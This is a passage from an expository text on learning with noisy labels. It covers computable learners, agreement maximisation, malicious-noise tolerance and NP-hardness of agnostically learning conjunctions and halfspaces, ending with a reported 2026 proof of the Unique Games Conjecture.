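The gap matters only when Δ is much smaller than ε. At half the limiting noise rate, Δ is about ε/2, and the lower bound is again of order d/ε. Randomised hypotheses avoid the difficulty near this limit because their limit is higher. The learner that reached 6/7 of the fixed-rule error needs only on the order of d/ε examples at noise rates slightly above ε/(1 + ε).

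### Finite dimension for every input length

For rules on n-bit strings, knowing that the VC dimension is finite gives very little information. There are only 2ⁿ strings, so every class has a dimension of at most 2ⁿ. The class of all possible rules has dimension 2ⁿ. It is learnable by the equivalence theorem, but the learner needs a sample of order 2ⁿ.

Learning from polynomially many examples requires d to grow at most polynomially in n. Noise multiplies the number of examples needed by at most a factor of order 1/ε, so a class that needs polynomially many clean examples still needs only polynomially many when the labels are noisy.

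### When the learner knows the distribution

The theorem requires the learner to succeed for every distribution, but a learner that knows D can sometimes learn a class of infinite VC dimension. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Benedek and Itai. In exam terms, let marks be uniform on a continuous scale, and let each rule pass either everyone or only a finite set of marks. The rules that pass only finite sets shatter every finite set of marks, so d is infinite.

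One clean example is nevertheless enough. A finite set of marks has probability zero, so a pass means that the target passes everyone, and a fail means that it fails practically everyone. But agreement maximisation can go badly wrong even without noise. If the target passes everyone, the rule that passes only the marks in the sample agrees with every example but is wrong about nearly all other candidates. Uniform convergence doesn't hold for this class, so the earlier proof that noise is tolerable doesn't apply.

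Hopkins and colleagues found a proof that doesn't need uniform convergence. It turns any learner for clean data into one for noisy labels:

1. Draw as many unlabelled inputs as the clean learner needs for an error of ε/2, and separately draw a sample with noisy labels.
2. Label the unlabelled inputs in every way that some rule in C would label them, and run the clean learner on each version.
3. Return the resulting hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels.

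One of the versions in step 2 labels the inputs as the target does. This version is a clean sample, so the clean learner very probably returns a hypothesis within ε/2 of the target. That hypothesis disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of at most η + ε/2. If step 1 draws k inputs, step 2 produces at most 2ᵏ hypotheses, so the sample-size formula for finite classes applies to them however large C is. With on the order of (k + log(1/δ))/ε² noisy examples, step 3 returns a hypothesis whose error is at most η + ε against the noisy labels, and therefore at most 2η + ε against the target.

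In Benedek and Itai's example, k is 1. Step 2 gives two hypotheses, "pass everyone" and "fail everyone", and step 3 picks the one that matches the majority of the noisy verdicts. At a noise rate of 0.2, 26 examples are enough to choose correctly with 99% confidence, and the error is then zero.

The same proof works when the learner knows only that D belongs to some family of distributions. For that setting, nobody has found a counterpart to VC dimension that determines which classes can be learned. Because the proof requires inputs drawn from D, it covers adversarial label noise but doesn't directly cover malicious or nasty noise, where the adversary also changes inputs. It also doesn't produce a fast algorithm, because its method may have to run the clean learner 2ᵏ times.

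Agreement maximisation can also fail for *partial* concept classes, whose rules leave some inputs undefined. For example, a halfspace may give no answer near its boundary. Zou counts a missing answer as a mistake and shows that another learner still succeeds with order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. Finite VC dimension therefore remains the condition for learning these classes with noisy labels, even though the usual proof method fails.

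### Learners that a computer can run

The equivalence theorem allows the learner to be any mathematical function from samples to hypotheses, including one that no program can compute even with unlimited time. *On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) shows that finite VC dimension no longer guarantees learnability when both the learner and its hypotheses must be computable.

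Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, proved that there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no computable learner, proper or improper, can learn. If all computer programs are numbered, the class contains a rule h_s for each number of steps s, and h_s accepts the number x if program x halts within s steps on input x. Each rule is easy to compute. As s increases, h_s keeps every number it already accepted and may add more, so the class, like the class of pass marks, shatters no pair of numbers.

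Suppose a computable learner for this class existed. For any large enough set of inputs, a program could simulate the learner on every labelling and find one on which the learner does badly, because no learner does well on all of them. No rule in the class can produce this forbidden labelling, since the learner does well on every labelling that a rule produces. Sterkenburg uses a theorem that lets programs refer to their own code to build a set of programs that compute the forbidden labelling of their own numbers. Each program halts exactly when its own label is 1. For large enough s, h_s therefore gives these numbers the forbidden labelling, which is a contradiction.

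In *Find a witness or shatter*, Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) showed that a class has a computable learner that competes with its best rule on arbitrarily labelled data exactly when its *effective* VC dimension is finite. For computable learners, this condition replaces finite VC dimension. The effective VC dimension is the smallest k for which a program, given any k + 1 inputs, can name a labelling that no rule in the class produces. It is infinite for Sterkenburg's class, so that class has no such learner.

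Noise can therefore change which classes a computer can learn. A program can list the rules in Sterkenburg's class and, if the labels are clean, stop at the first one that fits the whole sample. It will find one because the target is on the list. When the labels are arbitrary, there may be no such rule, and the program cannot tell whether a later rule would fit better than the best so far. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025), in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, describe this difference as a departure from the standard theory, where every class learnable from clean labels is also learnable from arbitrary ones.

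If the learner knows an upper bound η on the noise rate, it can instead stop at the first rule that disagrees with at most a fraction η + ε of the sample. With high probability the target meets this condition, so the search ends, and by uniform convergence the accepted rule's error against the target is at most 2η + 2ε. If the target does not meet the condition, the search may run forever. Sterkenburg's argument shows that this risk is unavoidable for his class, because no computable learner that halts on every sample can learn it.

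## How long does brute-force search take, and which classes have a shortcut?

Suppose each candidate takes 50 modules and passes overall by meeting every requirement on a hidden list. For each module, the list may require a pass, a fail or neither. That makes 3⁵⁰ possible lists (about 7 × 10²³), each corresponding to a conjunction over 50 variables. For an accuracy of 0.1 and 99% confidence, the formula for finite classes gives a sample size of only 3,012. But testing every list against those examples would take about 23 million years at a billion lists a second.

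With correct labels, the same problem takes a fraction of a second. *Machine Learning 7* (Garivier, 2019) gives the standard method. The learner starts with all 100 possible requirements and strikes out each one that some passing candidate does not meet. The true requirements stay on the list because every passing candidate meets them, so the final list accepts every pass in the sample and rejects every fail. This takes at most about 300,000 comparisons. However, a single fail recorded as a pass can make the learner strike out a true requirement. When labels may be wrong, no algorithm can maximise agreement for conjunctions in time polynomial in m and n unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

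### Searching labellings instead of rules

Two rules that label the sample identically disagree with the same examples, so the learner needs to test only one of them. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labellings of m inputs, which is polynomial in m when d is fixed. The learner still has to find those labellings among the 2ᵐ possible ones.

Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, use a procedure that does this with a yes/no check of whether any rule in C fits a given set of labelled examples. They designed it for learners that predict labels one at a time as inputs arrive, but it also works on a fixed sample:

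1. Start with a list that contains only the empty labelling.
2. Take the next input, and extend every labelling on the list by a 0 and by a 1.
3. Check each extension, and discard it if no rule in C produces it.
4. After the last input, count how many labels in the sample each surviving labelling gets wrong, and choose the best.

With pass marks as the class and 40, 60 and 75 as the inputs, the list after the first input is 0, 1. After the second it is 00, 01, 11, because a 40 cannot pass when a 60 fails. After the third it is 000, 001, 011, 111. The list never holds more than Π(t) labellings after t inputs, so the procedure needs on the order of m^(d+1) checks when d is fixed. For pass marks and 1,000 exam marks, it needs 1,001,000 checks.

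The check in step 3 is the problem a learner faces when labels are clean, so if that problem has a fast solution and d is fixed, agreement maximisation takes polynomial time. For some classes, such as Sterkenburg's class of halting programs, even the check is impossible. Delle Rose and colleagues credit Sterkenburg with a characterisation of the strong form of proper learning by computer that depends on whether a program can maximise agreement at all.

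When d grows with n, the number of labellings can grow exponentially. For conjunctions over 50 variables, d is 50, and the bound (em/d)^d for 3,012 examples exceeds 10¹¹⁰. That is far more than the number of rules, so Sauer's lemma does not help.

Halfspaces have a more precise count. According to *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025), the number of ways that halfspaces can label m points in n dimensions is

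2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)],

provided the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in the plane. The same work describes a simple search. Every labelling comes from a hyperplane through n of the sample points, after a slight adjustment that puts those n points on the correct sides. In the plane, the learner can draw a line through each pair of examples and test the few adjusted versions of each line.

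For 1,000 examples, there are about a million labellings in two dimensions, 1.65 × 10¹³ in five and 5.3 × 10²³ in ten. At a billion labellings a second, testing them all takes a thousandth of a second in two dimensions, about four and a half hours in five and 17 million years in ten.

Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026), in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give evidence that this growth is unavoidable. The best exact algorithms take time of order mⁿ when the number of dimensions n is fixed, and a substantially faster one would also speed up the well-studied problem of deciding whether any n + 1 of m given points lie on a common hyperplane. To turn that problem into agreement maximisation, they replace each point with two examples a tiny distance apart, one labelled 1 and the other 0. A halfspace agrees with exactly one of the two if its boundary misses the gap between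 them, and can agree with both if its boundary passes through the gap. For any n gaps, some boundary passes through all of them, but if the gaps are small enough, a boundary can pass through n + 1 only when the corresponding original points share a hyperplane. The highest possible agreement therefore determines whether n + 1 such points exist.

The lower bound rests on the conjecture that this geometric problem has no substantially faster algorithm. The bound holds without the conjecture for algorithms that only test which side of a hyperplane a point lies on, and Munteanu and colleagues say that basically all known algorithms are of this kind.

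A learner does not need the exact optimum, because its sample is only accurate to within ε. According to Munteanu and colleagues, the data structure in *Approximate Maximum Halfspace Discrepancy* (Matheny and Phillips, 2021) finds a halfspace within ε of the best in m + 1/εⁿ steps, up to logarithmic factors. This removes most of the dependence on m but keeps n in the exponent. In ten dimensions, 1/εⁿ is 10¹⁰ at ε = 0.1 and 10²⁰ at ε = 0.01. Munteanu and colleagues also prove a matching conditional lower bound for this approximate problem, although they note that it does not rule out algorithms whose running time is exponential in 1/ε but polynomial in n.

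### Classes with a fast exact search

For some classes, the learner can find the best rule without listing all the labellings. For pass marks, one sweep through the sorted examples is enough. In the earlier sample of ten marks, random noise turned a 22 into a pass and an 85 into a fail. A pass mark of 0 passes everyone, so it disagrees with the five fails in the sample. As the pass mark rises past each example, the number of disagreements falls by one if that example is a fail and rises by one if it is a pass. The successive counts are 5, 4, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, and the lowest, 2, occurs for pass marks between 46 and 53. Sorting m examples takes on the order of m log m steps, and the sweep takes m more.

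A similar sweep finds the best single interval. If each example labelled 1 has a weight of +1 and each example labelled 0 has a weight of −1, the number of agreements is the number of examples labelled 0 plus the total weight inside the interval. Kadane's algorithm adds up the weights from left to right and resets the running total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The highest total it reaches is the weight of the best interval.

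This shortcut becomes less effective in higher dimensions, where intervals become boxes with sides parallel to the axes. *Tight Hardness Results for Maximum Weight Rectangles* (Backurs, Dikkala and Tzamos, 2016) reports that the best known algorithm takes about m² steps in the plane and mⁿ in n dimensions. That is still much faster than trying every set of 2n sample points as the limits of the box, a method Garivier mentions, which takes at least order m²ⁿ steps for fixed n. The paper also shows that a substantially faster algorithm for arbitrary weights would yield a breakthrough in finding the heaviest group of mutually connected points in a network. For weights of +1 and −1, the case that matters for agreement, its evidence covers only algorithms that avoid fast matrix multiplication.

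Kearns and colleagues found a fast method for rules that divide a line into at most s pieces and give each piece a single label. Let E(i, j) be the fewest disagreements that a rule with at most j pieces can have on the i lowest marks. With one piece, the best choice is the majority label, so E(i, 1) is the smaller of the number of 0s and the number of 1s. For more pieces,

E(i, j) = the minimum over k of [E(i − k, j − 1) + the size of the minority among the last k labels],

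where k runs from 0 to i. The formula considers every possible length k for the last piece. Once k is fixed, the best labels for the remaining marks do not depend on what happens in the last piece, so the learner can look up a value it has already computed. This technique is called dynamic programming.

In the sample of ten marks, the one-piece rule disagrees with five labels, the two-piece rule with two, the four-piece rule with one and the six-piece rule with none. The six-piece rule therefore reproduces both flipped labels.

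These rules have d = s, because s + 1 alternating labels need s + 1 pieces. With 20 pieces and 1,000 marks, there are about 1.4 × 10⁴⁰ labellings, but the formula requires checking only about ten million combinations of i, j and k. Kearns and colleagues proved that the method works whenever the learner can quickly find the best rule for a single piece. They also used it to fit step functions and piecewise polynomials to numerical data.

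An even simpler method works for symmetric functions, the rules from the earlier label-flipping example that depend only on the number of ones in a bit string. On 50 bits, there are 2⁵¹ such rules, about 2.3 × 10¹⁵, and d is 51. The learner can choose the label for each number of ones separately, so it needs only one pass through the data to find the majority label for each.

Kearns and Li proved that this learner tolerates malicious noise at any rate up to ε/8, within a constant factor of the information limit. It needs on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples, as with clean data. A learner that sees only positive examples can tolerate a noise rate of only order ε/n for this class. Their proof applies to any class whose rules are constant on each of a small number of groups.

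Search can therefore be fast even when d is large, if the problem splits into parts that the learner can solve separately. Conjunctions do not split this way, because the value of adding a requirement depends on which candidates the other requirements already reject.

### Why a fast proper learner must also be a fast maximiser

Kearns and colleagues proved that anyone with an efficient proper learner for adversarial label noise, whose error is measured against the corrupted labels, can use it to maximise agreement efficiently on any data set. So if maximising agreement is slow for a class, proper learning is slow too, however the learner finds its rule.

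Let the data set contain m labelled examples, and run the learner with ε = 1/(m + 1). Whenever the learner asks for an example, draw one at random from the data set and then put it back. For this source of examples, a rule that disagrees with k members of the data set has an error of exactly k/m. If the best rule in C disagrees with k* of them, the learner's guarantee gives

k/m ≤ k*/m + ε < (k* + 1)/m.

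So k is less than k* + 1. Both are whole numbers and k cannot be below k*, so k = k*, and the learner has found a rule with maximum agreement. Since 1/ε = m + 1, its running time is polynomial in n and m. The learner may fail with probability δ, but running it several times and keeping the best rule makes failure as unlikely as desired.

In the model that Kearns and colleagues used, each input has only one label, so they first delete contradictory pairs, such as a 60 labeled pass and a 60 labeled fail. Every rule disagrees with exactly one example in such a pair, so deleting the pair lowers every rule's number of disagreements by one and does not change which rule is best.

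The converse holds when d grows at most polynomially in n. A sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² then has polynomial size, and by uniform convergence, running a fast agreement maximiser on it gives an efficient proper learner.

The proof requires the learner to return a member of C, because a hypothesis outside C might fit the data well without identifying the best rule in C. The learner must also work for every distribution, because the proof uses the data set itself as the distribution. A learner that works only for uniformly distributed inputs need not provide a fast maximiser.

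For malicious noise, Kearns and Li had already proved a looser equivalence that allows for approximate search. A rule's count is one plus the number of its disagreements with a sample that has equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If a fast algorithm always finds a rule in C whose count is at most r times the lowest possible, then a proper learner can tolerate a malicious noise rate of ε/(8r) in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and ln|C|. At that rate, a sample of m positive and m negative examples is very unlikely to contain more than εm/(2r) corrupt ones. The algorithm therefore returns a rule with at most about εm/2 disagreements, which is few enough to pass the test in Kearns and Li's theorem for finite classes.

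Conversely, a fast proper learner that tolerates a noise rate of ε/r gives an algorithm for finding a rule with at most 2r times the minimum number of disagreements. Tolerating a constant fraction of the information limit is therefore about as hard as minimizing disagreements to within a constant factor.

### Rerunning a learner until it gets clean data

When no fast maximiser is available, a learner designed for clean data can still tolerate a little malicious noise. Let s be the number of examples it needs to reach error ε/8 with probability at least 1/2. If the noise rate is well below 1/s, a batch of s examples probably contains no corrupt ones, and the learner works unchanged.

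Kearns and Li raised the tolerable rate to order (ln s)/s, provided this does not exceed a constant fraction of ε. At a rate of (ln s)/s, the probability that a whole batch is clean is

(1 − (ln s)/s)^s ≈ e^(−ln s) = 1/s.

Most batches contain corrupted examples, but the learner can run on many batches. The examples in a clean batch are ordinary draws from D, so each run produces a good hypothesis with probability about 1/(2s). With a number of runs polynomial in s and log(1/δ), at least one is very likely to succeed.

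The learner cannot tell which batches were clean, so it tests all the hypotheses on another noisy sample and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. As in Kearns and Li's theorem for finite classes, this test separates good hypotheses from bad ones when η is at most ε/8, and the number of test examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of hypotheses.

For s = 1,000, the rate (ln s)/s is about 0.0069, nearly seven times the simple threshold of 1/s. At this rate, a batch is clean about once in 1,024 attempts, and about 9,400 runs give a 99% chance of at least one success. At a noise rate of 0.05, a clean batch would occur about once in 2 × 10²² attempts. Rerunning keeps the computation polynomial but multiplies both the running time and the number of examples. Blanc and colleagues extended the guarantee to nasty noise.

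For conjunctions, the striking-out method needs on the order of n/ε clean examples, so rerunning it tolerates a malicious noise rate of order

(ε/n) ln(n/ε).

The information limit is ε/(1 + ε), which does not depend on the number of variables n. For n = 50 and ε = 0.1, the finite-class bound for clean data gives s = (8/ε)(50 ln 3 + ln 2), or 4,450 examples, so (ln s)/s is about 0.0019. The fast learner can tolerate about one corrupt example in 530, while brute-force search can tolerate nearly one in eleven. The fast learner's tolerance keeps falling as n grows.

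Kearns and Li narrowed the gap for conjunctions with at most k requirements. Each possible requirement rejects some of the failing candidates, which is useful, and some of the passing ones, which is costly. Their learner repeatedly adds the requirement with the lowest cost per newly rejected fail, and it stops when it has rejected all but a fraction ε/2 of the fails. It tolerates a noise rate of order

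ε/(k ln((k ln n)/ε)),

which depends mainly on the number of requirements in the target and hardly at all on the number of variables. For k = 5, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 0.0034, compared with 0.0009 for the rerunning formula and 0.091 for the information limit. These figures ignore the constants in the two algorithms' guarantees. They also describe particular algorithms, so they leave open whether a better one could get closer to the limit.

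## Is it hard even to come close to the maximum agreement?

Kearns and Li's fast learners for conjunctions tolerate far less noise than brute-force search. Much of that gap is unavoidable for a learner that must return a conjunction. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to find a conjunction that agrees with 51% of the examples, even when some conjunction agrees with 99% of them. The same is true of halfspaces.

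The class P contains the yes/no problems that a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm can solve. The class NP contains those for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. "Does some conjunction disagree with at most 20 of these examples?" belongs to NP, because an algorithm can quickly count the disagreements of any proposed conjunction. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is a *reduction*, a fast procedure that rewrites each instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one, so that solving the new instance also solves the old one.

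### From vertex cover to conjunctions

Suppose a city wants to put cameras at street corners so that every street has a camera at one end or both. If we treat the corners as vertices of a network and the streets as its edges, the corners with cameras form a *vertex cover*. Finding the smallest vertex cover is a standard NP-hard problem.

A *monotone* conjunction requires certain bits to be 1 and never requires a 0. In exam terms, it is a list of compulsory modules. Angluin and Laird proved that maximising agreement is NP-hard for this class. A special case of a reduction by Kearns and Li shows why. Treat each vertex of the network as a module, and build the following sample:

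- for each vertex i, a candidate who failed only module i and passed overall;
- for each edge, a candidate who failed only the two modules at its ends and failed overall.

Let S be a list of compulsory modules. The rule wrongly fails the candidate for vertex i exactly when i is in S, which gives |S| disagreements. It wrongly passes the candidate for an edge when neither end of the edge is in S. Therefore

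disagreements(S) = |S| + (number of edges with no end in S).

If S is a vertex cover, the second term is zero, so the minimum number of disagreements is at most the size of the smallest cover. It cannot be lower, because any list S can be turned into a cover without increasing the number of disagreements. If S misses an edge, adding one end of that edge creates one disagreement and removes at least one. Repeating this until no edge is missed gives a cover with no more vertices than the original list had disagreements. A fast algorithm for maximising agreement would therefore also find smallest vertex covers.

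For a triangle, the sample has six examples. The table shows the verdicts when modules 1 and 2 are compulsory, with disagreements in bold.

| Source | Module results | True label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 011 | 1 | **0** |
| Vertex 2 | 101 | 1 | **0** |
| Vertex 3 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge 1–2 | 001 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge 1–3 | 010 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge 2–3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

There are two disagreements, and any two corners of a triangle form a smallest cover. No other list has fewer. A list with no compulsory modules has three disagreements, a list with one has two, and a list with all three has three.

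Kearns and Li proved hardness for general conjunctions, which may also require a 0, and the same sample works for these conjunctions. In a network of n vertices, a rule that requires a fail in module i rejects every vertex candidate except the one for i, so it has at least n − 1 disagreements. Any n − 1 vertices form a cover, because every edge has at least one end among them, so the best monotone list has at most n − 1 disagreements. Requiring a fail therefore never beats the best monotone list.

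The reduction also preserves approximations. If an algorithm finds a monotone conjunction with at most r times the fewest disagreements, adding the missing vertices gives a cover at most r times the smallest size. A fast method finds a cover at most twice the smallest size by repeatedly taking both ends of an uncovered edge. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a proof that achieving any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. So coming within any such factor of the fewest disagreements is also NP-hard.

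Kearns and Li's full reduction starts from *set cover*, the problem of choosing a collection of sets with the least total weight that together contain every element. Vertex cover is the special case in which the elements are edges and each belongs to exactly two sets. Kearns and Li proved that a fast proper learner for conjunctions that tolerated malicious noise at a rate of ε/r would find covers with total weight at most 2r times the minimum.

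Ben-David, Eiron and Long point out in *On the Difficulty of Approximately Maximizing Agreements* that later results on set cover then rule out any approximation factor for disagreements that grows more slowly than log n. This assumes slightly more than P ≠ NP, namely that some problems in NP take longer than about n^(log log n) steps. Under that assumption, the noise rate that a fast proper learner for conjunctions can tolerate must shrink at least as fast as order ε/log n, while the information limit does not shrink as n grows.

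### Falling short by a fixed percentage

For halfspaces, Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn proved that maximising agreement exactly is NP-hard. A learner might still be useful if it came close to the maximum, and closeness is commonly measured by comparing either its disagreements or its agreements with those of the best rule. Suppose the best rule agrees with 99% of the sample. A learner with at most twice the fewest disagreements must agree with at least 98%, but a learner within a factor of 1.1 of the maximum agreement need only agree with 90%. If the best rule agrees with 80%, the two requirements become 60% and about 73%. Approximating the disagreements is therefore stricter than approximating the agreements when the data are clean, but less strict when they are noisy.

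Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk proved that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace whose number of disagreements is within any constant factor of the minimum. A fast proper learner with error at most aη + ε, for some constant a, could find such a halfspace if we drew its examples from the sample. So although halfspaces are learnable to error of order η, no fast proper learner can achieve this for every distribution unless NP problems have fast algorithms.

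Ben-David and colleagues studied agreements instead. They reduced from the problem of choosing true/false values for variables to satisfy as many conditions as possible, where each condition has a form like "x is true or y is false". Johan Håstad had proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 21/22 of the maximum number of satisfied conditions.

Their sample has a separate bit for each condition, so "x is true" and "x is false" have one each. To turn a choice of values into a conjunction, require a 0 in the bit of every condition that is false. Each demand contributes five examples:

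- two positive examples, each with a single 1, in the bit of one of the demand's two conditions;
- one negative example with a 1 for both conditions;
- two negative examples, each with a 1 for one of the conditions and a 1 for its opposite.

For k demands, the sample also includes 5k all-zero positive examples. A conjunction that requires some bit to be 1 gets all of these wrong, so it cannot come close to the maximum agreement.

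The conjunction agrees with four of a demand's five examples if the chosen values satisfy the demand, and with three if they don't. For instance, when exactly one of the demand's conditions is true, the only mistake is to reject the positive example for the false condition. When both are true, the only mistake is to accept the negative example that contains both. The maximum agreement is therefore 8k + s, where s is the largest number of demands that a single choice of values can satisfy.

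The hardness constant follows from a short calculation. Some choice of values always satisfies at least three-quarters of the demands, so s ≥ 3k/4 and 8k ≤ 32s/3. A conjunction that falls short of the maximum agreement by a fraction γ gives up at most

γ(8k + s) ≤ (35/3)γs

demands. By Håstad's theorem, no fast algorithm can always give up fewer than s/22, so none can guarantee a γ below 3/770. The best guarantee is at most 767/770 of the maximum agreement, or about 99.6%. A similar construction gives 415/418 for halfspaces.

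Later work lowered these limits. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share of the maximum agreement than the table shows.

| Result | Conjunctions | Halfspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | 767/770 (99.6%) | 415/418 (99.3%) |
| Bshouty and Burroughs | 58/59 (98.3%) | 84/85 (98.8%) |
| Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami | just over 1/2 | just over 1/2 |
| Guruswami and Raghavendra | – | just over 1/2 |

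A learner that always reached 98% of the maximum agreement would satisfy most users. The first two rows allow for such a learner, but the last two do not.

### Near-perfect rules that no fast algorithm can find

For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that agrees with a fraction 1/2 + ε of the labels, even on samples where some halfspace agrees with a fraction 1 − ε. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) credits this final result for halfspaces to two groups working independently. Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami proved the same for conjunctions.

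With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01, some list of requirements may match 9,900 labels while no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a list that matches 5,100. Matching 5,000 is easy, because either "pass everyone" or "fail everyone" agrees with at least half of any sample. If ε is zero, the problem is easy for both classes.

Suppose the adversary corrupts 1% of the labels. Brute-force search guarantees an error of about 1% against the corrupted labels and 2% against the target. A fast learner that must return a member of the class cannot guarantee an error as low as 49% against the corrupted labels, or 48% against the target. If the noise is random instead, fast algorithms can learn both classes.

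Malicious noise is no easier to handle here. Suppose the genuine examples in a hard sample are those that fit the near-perfect rule, and the adversary supplies the other 1%. The learner then receives the same data as before, so it cannot guarantee an error as low as 48% against the target. So no fast proper learner for conjunctions can tolerate a constant rate of malicious noise, however small, as n grows.

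Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010), in *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions*, give a simpler proof for halfspaces, which starts from a problem called *Unique Games*. Every vertex of a network must receive one of k labels, and every edge specifies a one-to-one matching between the labels at its two ends. A labelling satisfies an edge if the labels at its ends are matched. If some labelling satisfies every edge of a connected network, it is easy to find, because the label of one vertex determines all the others and there are only k labels to try. But Subhash Khot conjectured, in his Unique Games Conjecture, that it is NP-hard to tell networks where some labelling satisfies nearly every edge from networks where every labelling satisfies hardly any.

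The reduction gives each vertex a block of k numbers, one for each label. To make an example:

1. Pick a random edge, with ends u and v, and set the blocks of all other vertices to zero.
2. Fill v's block with random numbers from a bell curve, and copy each number to the matching position in u's block.
3. With probability ε for each copy, spoil it by adding another random number.
4. Toss a coin to choose the example's label. Raise every number in u's block by a minute amount if the label is 1, and lower it by the same amount if the label is 0.

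A halfspace can recover the coin toss by comparing the two numbers in one matching pair of positions. Their difference is exactly the minute shift unless the copy is spoiled, so this halfspace is right with probability at least 1 − ε. A halfspace that adds up the differences over many pairs does badly, because a single spoiled copy outweighs the shift. At ε = 0.01, the halfspace that compares one pair is right more than 99% of the time. One that adds up 500 pairs is right about 50.3% of the time, because all the copies are intact only 0.66% of the time.

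Any halfspace that clearly beats chance must therefore put most of its weight on a few positions in each block, and for many edges these positions must match. Labelling each vertex with a random one of its heavy positions then satisfies a fixed fraction of the edges on average. So no halfspace can clearly beat chance in a network where every labelling fails on almost every edge. In a network with a nearly perfect labelling, the halfspace that compares the chosen labels gets nearly every example right. A fast algorithm that found better-than-chance halfspaces whenever near-perfect ones existed would therefore distinguish the two kinds of network.

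### Fitting conjunctions with halfspaces

A sample that is hard to fit with one class may be easy to fit with another. In the vertex cover sample, everyone who passed overall had failed one module, and everyone who failed overall had failed two. The halfspace "pass anyone with at most one failed module" therefore fits every label. Ben-David and colleagues noticed that a ball always separates the positive examples from the negative ones in their own constructions too. They also found samples that are hard to fit with boxes but that a ball fits perfectly, and the reverse.

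Feldman and colleagues proved that noisy conjunctions remain hard to learn in the worst case even if the learner may return any halfspace. Every conjunction is a halfspace, since passing all of five listed modules means scoring at least 5 when each counts for one point. A general halfspace can give each module any weight and pass everyone whose total is high enough. Even when some conjunction agrees with a fraction 1 − ε of the examples, finding a halfspace that agrees with a fraction 1/2 + ε is NP-hard. This theorem implies the earlier ones for conjunctions and for halfspaces. It also covers the perceptron, support vector machines and other popular methods that return a halfspace.

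The proof works with disjunctions, which accept an input if at least one chosen bit is 1, and then swaps the labels to turn disjunctions into conjunctions. Roughly, each example is a grid of bits. A disjunction can predict the label from any single column, while a halfspace that spreads its weight over many columns predicts it barely better than chance.

A simplified grid with 100 rows and 1,000 columns shows the difficulty. In a positive example, every column contains a single 1 in a random row. In a negative example, each column independently is all zeros with probability 99% and all ones with probability 1%. The disjunction of the bits in any one column is correct on every positive example and on 99% of negative ones. A halfspace that counts all the ones cannot use the average total, which is 1,000 in both cases, but it can use the difference in spread. Positive examples have exactly 1,000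 ones, while the total for negative examples varies widely and is below 1,000 about 46% of the time. Accepting every grid with at least 1,000 ones is therefore correct about 73% of the time.

Feldman and colleagues removed this clue by constructing two column distributions that match in their first four moments, not just their averages. The invariance principle, a generalisation of the central limit theorem, then implies that a sum over many columns has nearly the same distribution for both labels. A halfspace that does better than chance must therefore rely heavily on a few columns, and those columns can be used to find a solution to Label Cover, an NP-hard labelling problem.

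A halfspace can rely on a column whose weight is tiny relative to the others. For example, a halfspace that accepts when 10¹⁰⁰x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5 depends entirely on x₂ whenever x₁ = 0. To decide which columns a halfspace relies on, the proof therefore removes the largest weights one at a time until those left are of comparable size. If this takes too many steps, the proof sets all but a limited number of the largest weights to zero, which barely changes the agreement.

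Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that the problem stays hard for richer hypotheses. A *polynomial threshold function* accepts an input when a polynomial in its coordinates is positive. At degree 1 it is a halfspace, and at degree 2 it can also award or deduct points for pairs of modules. They proved that finding a degree-2 function with agreement 1/2 + ε is NP-hard even when some halfspace has agreement 1 − ε. Assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, they also proved that for any fixed degree r, no fast algorithm can find a degree-r function with agreement 1/2 + ε, even when some degree-r function has agreement 1 − ε. If some degree-r function fits the sample perfectly, linear programming finds one in polynomial time by treating each product of up to r coordinates as a separate variable.

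### What the assumptions are worth now

The Unique Games Conjecture is now a theorem. OpenAI released its model's proof on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, the theorem gives a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, to Unique Games with a fixed number of labels. If the 3SAT instance has a solution, some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the edges; otherwise, every labelling satisfies at most a fraction δ.

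Diakonikolas and colleagues used a version of the conjecture in which the second fraction shrinks as a power of the number of labels. They note that this version is equivalent to Khot's original, so their theorem for every fixed degree r now holds under P ≠ NP alone. The results on conjunctions and halfspaces already held under that assumption, because their proofs start from problems that were known to be NP-hard.

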